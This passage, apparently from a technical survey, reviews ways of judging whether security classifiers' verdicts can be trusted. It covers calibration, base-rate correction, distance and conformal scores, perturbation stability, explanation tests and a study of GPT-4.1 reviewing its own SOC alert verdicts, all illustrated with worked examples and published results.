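A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out to be malicious. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts labelled decisions into bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of decisions in the bin) × |average confidence − share of correct verdicts|

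For example, 800 of 1,000 decisions might have an average confidence of 0.98 and be right 95% of the time, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.70 and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.044.

A useless classifier can have a low calibration error. The program that closes every event in the earlier worked example would have a calibration error of zero if it gave each verdict a confidence of 0.999. Calculating the error separately for each class is therefore also worthwhile.

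Three methods are in common use for correcting the probabilities, and all of them need labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the raw score s:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The fitting procedure chooses the slope a and intercept b that best fit the labels. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, T, which divides the raw score on the log-odds scale. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a probability of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.98 (49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (7 to 1).

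Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that the corrected probability never falls as the score rises. If four equal groups of past cases, in order of score, have malicious rates of 1%, 5%, 3% and 20%, the method merges the middle two and assigns both a rate of 4%. *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses it instead of Platt scaling because the outputs of random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, do not follow an S-shaped curve well. The paper also reports that detection of one rare web attack rose from 40% to 64% after that attack's alert threshold was lowered to 0.30, so calibration alone does not explain the gain. Because isotonic regression is so flexible, it needs many labels, which are scarce for rare attacks.

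### Why recalibration may leave the review queue unchanged

Suppose analysts can review the 50 least confident of 1,000 decisions. Temperature scaling may lower every confidence value, but it doesn't change the order of the decisions, so the analysts review the same 50 cases and miss the same errors among the other 950. This is true of any correction that preserves the order of confidence. The team can still use the corrected values to estimate how many errors to expect in the 50 cases they review.

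In *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the function-call structure of Android apps, leaving out one of four malware types at a time. They fitted the corrections on 200 apps of the known types. They measured ranking by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted decisions as the share accepted varies, so a lower value is better.

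| | AURC, known malware types | AURC, half benign apps and half unseen type |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2064 | 0.4414 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.2064 | 0.4414 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1055 | 0.4867 |

Temperature scaling changed nothing to four decimal places. Platt scaling did change the ranking, because its intercept can shift all the scores towards one class. For example, suppose two apps have malicious probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60. The first verdict is "benign" with a confidence of 0.70, and the second is "malicious" with a confidence of 0.60. If the intercept triples the odds, the probabilities become 0.56 and 0.82. The second app is still the more suspicious, but its verdict is now also the more confident, and the first verdict has changed to "malicious".

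So the intercept can help or harm. On unseen malware types, Platt scaling reduced the detector's accuracy from 57.7% to 48.5%. Part of this drop may come from the base rate, since malware made up 75% of the apps used for fitting but only half of those in this test. On unseen types, every fitted correction made the probabilities worse, and none ranked errors better than the uncorrected scores did. Even without correction, the detector's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only about as well as chance.

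In a SOC that closes every event below a fixed score, an intercept does not help find missed attacks. The closed events all received the same verdict, and Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps them in the same order. Isotonic regression can make the ranking slightly worse by giving several events the same value. The argument is weaker with three or more classes, because even temperature scaling can then reorder cases by confidence.

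### A score of 0.9 when one event in a thousand is malicious

Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of malicious and benign cases, because it would learn little about attacks if only one training event in a thousand were an attack. Even if the resulting scores are perfectly calibrated for the training data, they can be badly wrong for real traffic.

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With balanced classes, the prior odds were 1 to 1, so the evidence in the score must have supplied the whole factor of 9. In other words, that score is nine times as common among malicious cases as among benign ones. To apply it to traffic with a different base rate, one replaces the prior odds:

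corrected odds = odds from the score × (present odds of malice / odds of malice in training)

If 0.1% of traffic is malicious, the present odds are 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001001. Multiplying by 9 gives corrected odds of about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%. Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 9% of malicious events and 1% of benign events receive this score. Among 100 malicious and 99,900 benign events, 9 attacks and 999 false alarms would receive it, and 9 / 1,008 is about 0.9%. At this base rate, an event would need an original score of about 0.9999 to have a 90% chance of being malicious.

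The calculation is exact only if nothing but the base rate differs, which is the label-shift assumption again. The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it doesn't change which cases rank as more suspicious. It does make the score usable for decisions that depend on an actual probability, such as whether an alert is worth an analyst's time.

### Calibrated detectors and attacks they had not seen

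In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) tested how long good calibration lasts in intrusion detection. The study used three common classifiers (logistic regression and two that combine decision trees, random forest and XGBoost) and two public collections of network records, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Each collection has an official training file and test file. Alalawi tested the classifiers first on held-out records from the training file, then on the official test file. The NSL-KDD test file contains attack types that its training file lacks, while the two UNSW-NB15 files have the same categories of attack.

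| | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the official test file | Some types are new | Same categories as in training |
| Calibration error on held-out training records | 0.000 to 0.007 | 0.011 to 0.030 |
| Calibration error on the official test file | 0.170 to 0.209 | 0.025 to 0.068 |
| How well a second model could tell the two files apart (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfectly) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

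All the classifiers had excellent calibration on held-out records, which is the usual test. On NSL-KDD, calibration was poor once new attacks appeared. The classifiers labelled many of these attacks as normal traffic with high confidence, which is the worst kind of error for a SOC. XGBoost recognised only 8% of the attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine. The inputs had visibly changed in both collections (last row of the table), but calibration collapsed only on NSL-KDD, so a change in inputs is not a reliable sign that calibration has failed.

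To find out which unfamiliar attacks a two-class detector misses, Alalawi removed one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data and tested whether the detector still flagged it. The detector still caught at least 98% of the attacks in six of the seven families, including denial-of-service floods, worms and backdoors, because they looked enough like other attacks or unlike normal traffic. For the seventh family, Fuzzers, which bombard a program with random input in search of flaws, detection fell from 90% to 40%.

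Fuzzers were the attack family most like benign traffic, though not the one most unlike the other attacks. Their score for separability from benign traffic was 0.94, while every other family scored about 0.998 or more. Alalawi describes the detector as confidently labelling Fuzzers benign, but the average benign probability across the family was only 0.59, including the 40% of records that the detector caught. If the cut-off was 0.5, the missed records must have averaged between 0.65 and 0.98, so some were silent failures and others might have reached a reviewer.

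Recalibrating on held-out training data did not help, and temperature scaling raised the random forest's calibration error on NSL-KDD from 0.170 to 0.205. Labels from the new environment were more useful. With 100 labelled records from the official test file, isotonic regression reduced XGBoost's calibration error from 0.206 to 0.047. Many SOCs could label 100 records, but each such sample contained only 4 to 8 of the 17 new attack types, so the average improvement may not extend to the types missing from the sample. Recalibrating with labelled Fuzzers records did not improve detection of Fuzzers, which fell from 40% to 34%.

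Most of the cost reduction came from moving the threshold. Alalawi counted a missed attack as ten times as costly as a false alarm and used the threshold that this ratio implies for calibrated scores. At that threshold, XGBoost's uncorrected scores cost 1.65 units per record and its recalibrated scores cost 0.13. Tuning the threshold on the same labels, without correcting the scores, also reduced the cost to 0.13.

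Both collections contain simulated traffic, with attacks far more common than in a real SOC, so the exact figures will not transfer. The important finding for an audit is that even a good calibration result on familiar data provides no evidence about attacks that resemble normal activity and were absent from that data.

### Comparing a case with its neighbours

The second family of scores uses the labelled cases directly. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, give two reasons to distrust a decision, whichever classifier made it. The training data may contain too few similar cases, or the similar cases may have mixed labels. In their toy example, a classifier with over 90% accuracy judges two points far from all its training data. It gets one right and one wrong, and no one could have told from the data which was which. A third point lies in a dense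 region with mixed labels. Confidence is often low in such a region, but it can be high far from the data, so distance from the training data might help identify unreliable decisions that confidence misses.

The Trust Score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compares two distances:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest case of any other class / distance to the nearest case of the predicted class

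The method first discards a chosen share of the most isolated training cases in each class, since a single mislabelled or unusual case could otherwise distort the result. Suppose the classifier calls an event benign, and the event lies 2 units from the nearest remaining benign case and 6 from the nearest malicious one. Its Trust Score is 6/2, or 3. If the distances were 4 and 3, the score would be 3/4, or 0.75, indicating that the event is closer to a known malicious case than to a benign one, despite the classifier's verdict.

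Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small standard datasets with three types of classifier, and it identified wrong verdicts better than confidence did. It helped little or not at all on images, which have many more dimensions, and they call the result on the hardest image dataset essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. None of these tests involved attackers or changes over time. Security data often has thousands of features, so the image results may better indicate what a SOC could expect.

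Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under assumptions about how the classes are spread out, a high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier for those inputs, and a low score means it disagrees. The best possible classifier still makes mistakes when malicious and benign cases have the same recorded inputs, so they do not claim that the score predicts errors. The score is also a ratio of distances, so distances of 20 and 60 give the same score of 3 as distances of 2 and 6, and an event unlike anything in the training data can look trustworthy.

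CADE keeps the scale that the Trust Score discards. It begins by training a neural network to compress each case into a few numbers, so that cases of the same class end up close together and cases of different classes end up far apart. It then finds the centre of each class and the typical distance of that class's members from it. For a new case, it calculates, for every class,

scaled distance = |distance to the class centre − median distance of the class's members| / typical spread of those distances

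The spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between the members' distances and their median, multiplied by a constant. CADE takes the smallest scaled distance over all classes and flags the case if it exceeds 3.5. Suppose benign cases have a median distance of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, and malicious cases have a median distance of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5. A new file lies 2.0 from the benign centre and 4.0 from the malicious one, so its scaled distances are 5 and 4. The smaller, 4, exceeds 3.5, so CADE flags the file as unlike either class. Because the formula uses an absolute value, even a file exactly at the benign centre would have a scaled distance of 5 from the benign class.

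In tests on eight families of Android malware, Yang and colleagues left one family at a time out of training. CADE detected the omitted family with an average F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, the earlier method described below. The security company Blue Hexagon let them repeat the test on its Windows malware. When trained on 10 families, CADE detected 153 of 160 new families, with an F1 score of 0.95. With 15 training families, the F1 score fell to 0.87, largely because new variants of those families had also moved away from the family centres.

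These figures measure how well CADE finds new families, which is a different task from finding wrong verdicts. In Alalawi's experiment, the detector still recognised six of seven hidden families as attacks, so a warning about any of those six would usually have led an analyst to a correct verdict. CADE can also miss errors on familiar cases because it does not use the classifier's verdict. If the classifier labels a file benign but the file sits in the middle of the malicious cluster, CADE does not flag it. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) raises a similar concern that scoring drift without the classifier may be a problem when a particular model's accuracy matters.

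### Credibility as a rank

A distance of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary cases are that far away. Conformal methods measure this by ranking the new case among labelled ones. Transcend applied the idea to malware, and *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a faster system called Transcendent.

The method needs a measure of strangeness, or nonconformity, which can be any number that is higher when a case fits a class less well. Examples are the distance to the class centre and the share of a random forest's trees that voted against the verdict. Transcendent calculates this number for the new case and for past cases of the predicted class, called calibration cases. The verdict's credibility is the fraction of calibration cases that are at least as strange as the new case.

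Suppose the classifier calls an event benign, and the team has 199 calibration cases that really were benign. Put the new event among them and sort all 200 from the strangest to the most ordinary. If the new event is benign and arose in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions. If 3 of the 199 calibration cases are at least as strange as the new event, it is in fourth place. The chance of an ordinary benign event landing in the first four places is 4/200, so its credibility is 0.02. In general,

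credibility = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as strange) / (1 + number of calibration cases)

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) counts the new case this way. The formula in Barbero and colleagues leaves it out and would give 3/199, or 0.015. The difference is small unless the event is stranger than all 199 cases, when its credibility would be 0 instead of 0.005. A credibility of 0 would imply that ordinary events are never that strange, which 199 cases cannot establish.

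A credibility of 0.02 means that about 2% of ordinary benign events would look at least this strange, not that the verdict has a 2% chance of being right. The probability that a case is drifting depends on how common drifting cases are as well as on its credibility, although Barbero and colleagues interpret low credibility as a high probability of drift. In the worked example, about 2,000 of the 99,900 daily benign events would score 0.02 or lower against benign calibration cases even without drift. If drift affected only ten events that day, nearly all the low scores would be false warnings.

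Most of the evidence for credibility comes from Android malware. Barbero and colleagues trained a linear classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month of the next four years, using about 259,000 apps in total. They chose thresholds to maximise F1 among the accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. With the simplest version of the system, which uses a single calibration set, F1 averaged 0.44 for all apps and 0.76 for the accepted ones. When they applied thresholds to the classifier's probabilities instead, F1 among the accepted apps was 0.39.

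This gap is surprisingly large. For a linear classifier, the paper suggests treating a case as stranger the closer it is to the boundary between the classes. Credibility then ranks the cases within each predicted class in the same order as confidence, so with a suitable threshold for each class, either score would accept the same apps. If the experiment used this measure, the gap must have come from how the probabilities were produced or where the search placed the thresholds. A more elaborate version, which trains ten classifiers and takes a vote, reached 0.95, and its extra classifiers do add information.

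In two versions, F1 among the rejected apps was 0, so the classifier had missed all the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues take the score to mean that the classifier would have got every rejected app wrong, but F1 gives no credit for benign apps correctly labelled benign. Finding the missed malware is valuable, but analysts may also have received many harmless apps that the classifier had judged correctly.

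How well credibility works depends on the strangeness measure. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) trained a classifier on ordinary Windows programs and tested it on packed ones, whose code has been compressed or encrypted. Its F1 score fell from 99.53 to 72.56 out of 100. Converting a misleading probability into a rank does not correct it, and conformal scores built from the classifier's own probabilities tended to accept more of the errors on packed programs than the alternatives did.

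### What exchangeability requires

The step from "fourth of 200" to "2%" holds only if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable. Hallberg Szabadváry defines this as every ordering of the cases being equally probable. If someone shuffled the 200 benign events, nothing in the data should help anyone guess which arrived last. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging population are exchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that exchangeability is often an unrealistic assumption where the order or location of observations carries information, as it often does in security logs. Logins at night differ from logins at noon, and one attack can produce hundreds of related events.

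Drift breaks exchangeability because new cases come from a different population than the calibration cases. The consequences depend on what has changed. When a company introduces a new remote-access service, harmless logins look strange and receive low credibility, even if the classifier still judges them correctly. An intruder who has learned to imitate an administrator produces events that look ordinary and receive high credibility. A change in the base rate alone does not invalidate a comparison within one class, because the cases in each class still look as they did before.

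Selective labels can break exchangeability even without drift. A SOC's confirmed benign cases are mostly false alarms, because those are the events analysts investigated. False alarms look more suspicious than typical benign events. If a team uses them as calibration cases, a closed event looks ordinary by comparison and gets too high a credibility, even if it is an attack. To avoid this, the team would need calibration cases from random checks of closed events.

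Teams can look for signs that exchangeability has failed. While it holds, credibility values computed with the true class and random tie-breaking are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) studies how they depart from this pattern after a change. But the values can stay evenly spread even when the data has changed. In a simulation, Hallberg Szabadváry used one measurement to predict a related one, then shifted their averages by 20 and 10 standard deviations. The old and new data formed entirely separate clusters, but the credibility values stayed evenly spread, so no test based on them could have detected the change.

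In that simulation the predictions also remained valid, because the relation between the two measurements had not changed. Such a monitor responds only to changes that affect its strangeness measure. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that an attacker who knows the measure might be able to design a change the monitor does not detect.

### Costs and missed errors

Running times in the table come from different datasets and machines, so they show only the rough scale of the work.

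| Score | What it needs | What it costs | Which errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, margin or entropy | The classifier's output | Almost nothing | Confident mistakes, such as a new attack with a high benign probability |
| Trust Score | Labelled cases of every class and a sensible distance | A search for the nearest cases at each decision | Attacks close to benign cases, and some cases far from everything |
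| CADE | Enough correctly labelled cases per class and a second neural network | About 24 minutes for a set of 130,702 network flows | Attacks close to the benign centre, and wrong verdicts on familiar cases |
| Credibility | A strangeness measure and labelled calibration cases exchangeable with the new ones | 11.5 to 46 processor hours to calibrate on a year of Android apps | Attacks that look ordinary for the class the classifier chose |

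The original Transcend would have needed an estimated 1.9 years of processor time for the same Android data, because it retrains the classifier once for every training case. Labelling usually takes more resources than computation. All the scores below the first row depend on labelled cases, which become less useful as attackers and systems change.

Distance scores are weakest on missed attacks. In *Trustworthy Intrusion Detection*, Pitsiorlas, Arvanitakis and Kountouris compressed the NSL-KDD records with a neural network, measured each record's distance from the nearest training record, and compared that distance with the size of the detector's error. The correlation was 0.57 among false alarms but only 0.07 among missed attacks, which made up about 36% of all attacks. The detector flags records that the network reconstructs badly, and unusual but harmless records are likely to be both distant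 and hard to reconstruct, which may explain much of the correlation among false alarms.

Confidence and distance together catch more kinds of error than either alone, since a verdict can be doubtful because the case is borderline or because it is unfamiliar. They are much less useful for catching an attack that resembles benign activity. Such an attack may have a high benign probability, lie close to known benign cases and rank as ordinary among them, all because of the same recorded inputs, in which case the three favourable scores are little better evidence than one. The Fuzzers records in Alalawi's study are a likely example, because they were the attacks closest to benign traffic, although the study did not compute a distance score for them.

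## Probing a decision with altered inputs, explanations and a second reading

A classifier's confidence in a decision is available without extra computation. A team can also run the model again on slightly altered copies of the case or on selected parts of it, or have a language model review the evidence a second time. These checks multiply the computation, so they are worth running only if they catch errors that confidence doesn't reveal.

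### Stability under small changes

One way to test a verdict is to make several slightly altered copies of the case, run the classifier on each, and see whether the verdict changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use two measures:

label stability = share of altered copies that get the original verdict

confidence deviation = average absolute difference between the original confidence and each copy's confidence

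Suppose a classifier calls a file benign with a confidence of 0.80. It also calls five of six altered copies benign, with confidences of 0.78, 0.82, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.70, but calls the sixth malicious at 0.55. The label stability is 5/6, or 0.83, and the confidence deviation is 0.07. Kalita and Singh average the stability with one minus the deviation to get a consistency score, here 0.88. The deviation can miss a reversed verdict, since a sixth copy classified as malicious at 0.80 would have added nothing to it.

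To see what such a score can add to confidence, consider what has to happen for a verdict to flip. A neural network computes a raw output for each class and then converts these outputs to probabilities. In the following argument, the margin is the gap between the two largest raw outputs, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the raw outputs. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

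margin ≤ √2 × size of the change

Suppose an alteration flips a verdict from benign to malicious, and let b and m be the changes in the raw outputs for those two classes. Before the alteration, "benign" led "malicious" by at least the margin. Afterwards "malicious" is level or ahead, so the changes must have closed that lead:

margin ≤ m − b ≤ |m| + |b|

Because (|m| − |b|)² cannot be negative, (|m| + |b|)² is at most 2(m² + b²). Taking square roots gives

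margin ≤ √2 × √(m² + b²) ≤ √2 × size of the change

The last step holds because the size of the change also includes changes in the scores of any other classes. If the raw outputs are 3 for benign and 1 for malicious, the margin is 2, and a flip needs a change of at least 1.41. The smallest such change lowers the benign output by 1 and raises the malicious output by 1. The proof works for any set of class scores, including the vote shares of a random forest.

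Whether a verdict flips depends on its margin and on how far the alteration moves the outputs. The team already knows the margin from the first run, so stability can add information only if, among cases with the same original outputs, alterations move the outputs a different distance for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Kalita and Singh tested this on images by sorting them into ten groups by margin and checking whether the size of the change separated right from wrong verdicts within each group. They measured separation by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC was 0.515, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

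### What 201 evaluations on images found

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on photographs and retinal scans. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees, blurring it slightly or making it 10% brighter. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts on ordinary images.

| Classifiers | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
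|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (only the last layer trained for the task) | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Convolutional networks trained fully on the task | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was worse than confidence by 0.057 and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Adding stability to a model that already used confidence and margin changed its AUROC by only 0.001. Stability also did little to expose silent failures, the confident mistakes that never reach a reviewer. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, while the plain margin had 0.773.

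Altered copies were more useful for improving the confidence estimate. In the fully trained networks, averaging the confidence over flipped and shifted copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.920 for a single run to 0.939.

The inequality also allows a check that needs no labels and only one run for each new case. A team takes, say, 199 past cases, finds the largest change that any of the alterations causes in each, and multiplies it by √2. The 190th smallest of these values becomes the threshold, and a new case passes if its margin exceeds it. If the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, the chance that it passes and an alteration still flips the decision is at most 5%. This guarantee held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of the cases that passed, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee covers only flips, though, not errors. On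 corrupted images, fewer than 1% of cases passed.

### Where the extra runs helped

Stability did add information when the confidence itself was distorted. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a verdict that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. However, a team needs labelled examples to learn how to combine stability with confidence. The gain from combining them was 0.13 when those examples had the same kind of noise, but only 0.002 when they had every other kind of corruption and no noise. A SOC facing a new kind of drift would be in the second situation, with labelled examples only of other kinds.

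The other exception was images that an attacker had altered with tiny pixel changes, computed to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. At the smallest attack strength, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images usually got higher confidence than clean ones. For ranking errors in the mixture of clean and attacked images, the AUROC was 0.87 for consistency and 0.32 for confidence.

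Kalita and Singh then let the attacker aim for stability as well. When the attack was twice as strong as before and put the most weight on stability, the detection AUROC fell to 0.09. But only 6% of these attacks still changed the verdict, compared with 98% when the attacker ignored stability. They tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that the check is robust.

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need to compute tiny changes to the classifier's inputs. We also can't tell from a decision's stability whether an intruder controls the backup account from the earlier example, because the recorded fields are the same either way.

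### Stable and wrong

The retinal scans show that wrong verdicts can be very stable. One frozen network classified 63% of the scans correctly, but its average label stability was 0.91. It correctly classified only 12% of the scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong verdicts on those scans were as stable as its other verdicts.

Part of the cause was a change in the base rate. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and a quarter of the test scans, so the network had learned to favour other classes. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on photographs by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but their label stability was still 0.82. On the retinal scans, correcting for the true base rate raised the average detection rate for drusen from 14% to 53% across all the networks in that comparison. Attacks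 are the rare class in a SOC, so a classifier that favours "benign" in the same way could miss them even when its label stability is high.

### Alterations that suit network records and files

A stability test is valid only if the alterations leave the true label unchanged. This is easy to check for photographs. Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model classify 360 altered images, and it assigned each one its original class. It is harder to check for network records. Reducing 50 failed logins to 5, for example, could change a record of a password-guessing attack into a record of an employee forgetting a password.

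Records also have to be possible. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, list four types of rule for network flows:

- Durations and packet counts cannot be negative, and the protocol must be one of the allowed values.
- The largest packet must be at least as long as the average packet, which must be at least as long as the smallest.
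- Flags that exist only in the TCP protocol must be zero for other protocols.
- Calculated fields must match their sources, so changing the largest packet length also changes the range of packet lengths.

A record can satisfy all of these rules and still be one that no real traffic would produce. El-Mahmoud and colleagues treat realism as a separate test, which they did not run. A SOC might reasonably try moving a login by a few minutes within the same shift, or replacing one workstation with another that has the same role. An analyst would still need to confirm that such changes are harmless in that SOC's network.

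For files, one could add unused bytes to a program and run it in a sandbox to confirm that it behaves as before. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) instead disturbed the structural features that a malware classifier uses. At a noise level of 40%, an ordinary classifier's detection rate fell to 87%. The rate fell much less for a classifier trained on disturbed copies that combined its verdicts over many random versions of each file. This is evidence about how well classifiers resist altered files, but it doesn't establish that unstable verdicts on ordinary files are more often wrong.

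### Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Altering a case can also show which parts of it produced the verdict. A feature attribution gives each input field a number for how far it pushed the score towards one class or the other. LIME, a common method, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP replaces many combinations of fields with values from other cases and averages each field's effect on the score.

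These explanations can misdescribe the model, so researchers test them by running the classifier again. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. GPT-4o labelled messages in Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment, as normal or critical. Each message consisted of a few fields, such as its direction, its function code and the time since the previous message. In a second call that could not change the label, GPT-4o copied out fields as evidence for the label and proposed one edit that should reverse it.

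| Test | Input for the new run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the cited fields | Same verdict in 95.64% of cases |
| Necessity | Everything except the cited fields | Verdict flipped in 73.15% |
| Counterfactual | The message with the proposed edit | Verdict flipped in 23.43% |

Removing the cited fields flipped 95% of "critical" verdicts but only 44% of "normal" ones. The explanations were therefore weakest for normal verdicts, which are the ones that close a case. This is probably because a normal verdict rests on the absence of anything suspicious, which no particular field can show. The messages were also so short that removing two or three fields left something unlike any real Modbus message, which may partly explain the flips. The low success rate for single edits suggests that the model predicted its own behaviour poorly.

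All three tests compare the explanation with the model's own verdict, so an explanation of a wrong verdict can pass all of them. If a classifier closes the backup alerts because they involve a familiar account and server, an explanation that cites those two fields is accurate, even when an intruder is using the account and the verdict is wrong.

### Explanations built from impossible records

LIME and SHAP run the classifier on records that they make up, some of which break the rules for network flows. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explanation method uses only valid records, two models that behave identically on valid records get identical explanations. This guarantee no longer holds once a model's response to an invalid record can influence the explanation. The explanation of a network detector may then depend on how the detector treats a UDP flow with TCP flags, which it will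 never encounter.

They built versions of four explanation methods that follow the rules to varying degrees, and tested them on four public intrusion-detection datasets. For LIME, they compared the standard and rule-based versions in 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. In six of these, standard LIME chose the same top features in every repetition, which looks like a sign of reliability. In those six, the rule-based version's top features had an average overlap between repetitions of only 0.575, where 1 means identical features.

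In the other six combinations, though, the rule-based version was more repeatable. On the NSL-KDD dataset, for instance, the overlap for a random forest rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The experiment shows that repeatability depends heavily on how LIME generates its records. The rule-based version changed both the sampling and the repair of invalid records, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

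A second measure was the correlation between a feature's stated importance and the drop in the score when an average value replaced it. Its sign differed between the two versions in 5 of 12 comparisons, and in four of those the rule-based version had the negative sign. A negative sign suggests a worse explanation, but the measure isn't a neutral test because inserting averages can create invalid records. Different explanation methods also gave different results for the same model. For one neural network on NSL-KDD, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137.

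Unstable explanations might be a sign that a verdict is wrong. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that, in a network of connected devices, small input changes altered the size of attributions more for attacks than for benign traffic. But the sample it used to test stability contained only three missed attacks per model, too few to tell whether unstable explanations accompany errors. Whether explanations match the model is also a separate question from how they affect the analysts who read them.

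### Conflict between pieces of evidence

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, turn attributions into a reliability score. They add up the evidence for a class (support) and the evidence against it (opposition), then calculate

conflict = 2 × the smaller of support and opposition / (support + opposition)

To measure stability, they disturb the data or refit the model many times and record how often each field keeps pushing in the same direction. Fields with larger attributions count for more in the average. The final score is

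reliable evidence score = (1 − conflict) × stability

Suppose two alerts each have net evidence of 2 towards "benign", which gives a confidence of 0.88 in a logistic model. The first has support of 2.2 and opposition of 0.2, so its conflict is 0.17. The second has support of 10 and opposition of 8, so its conflict is 0.89. If both have a stability of 0.9, the first alert's score is 0.75 and the second's is 0.10.

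At equal confidence, a change of a given size reverses a high-conflict verdict no more easily than a low-conflict one. Opoku and Banahene interpret high conflict as a sign that a decision is easy to flip, but by their own formula, the amount of evidence that must change sides is half the net evidence, which is 1 for both alerts. Conflict would matter if disturbances grew with the total amount of evidence, or if high-conflict verdicts were wrong more often.

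Some of the support for the second possibility comes from synthetic data, built so that conflicting evidence made the labels less reliable. Among the most confident 40% of verdicts, Opoku and Banahene found error rates of 7.1% in the quarter with the least conflict and 17.4% in the quarter with the most. They also tested public datasets from medicine, finance and other fields, but none of SOC alerts or network traffic. Among confident predictions of diabetes, the corresponding error rates were 5.0% and 17.7%. The pattern reversed in a bank-marketing dataset, where the error rates were 17.6% at low conflict and 0.7% at high conflict.

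Adding conflict to confidence and attribution spread improved the ranking of errors on seven of ten further datasets. Among verdicts that were already confident, low confidence was still the best single score for ranking errors on eight of the ten. A team would need a fair number of labelled mistakes to find out whether high or low conflict signals an error in its own data. For attacks that imitate normal activity, low conflict may be the more dangerous sign, because nearly every recorded field supports "benign".

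### When a language model reviews its own verdict

A language model with access to the logs can look for evidence that the classifier never received. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), using four days of replayed logs that contained a staged attack. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 from the attack. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, received one alert at a time, searched the logs and decided whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst.

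The simplest of five approaches allowed the model up to three searches and one verdict. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the other four missed more. In two of those four, the model reviewed its own work with its earlier reasoning still in its context.

| Review method | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts made wrong | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine: the model criticises and revises its verdict | 16 | 79 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
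| Chain-of-Verification: the model writes and answers checking questions | 25 | 132 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

These before-and-after comparisons isolate the effect of the review step, since the alerts and the first investigation are the same. The study did not run the same reviews in a fresh context, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from sharing context with the first investigation. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly turned escalations into closures and reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had.

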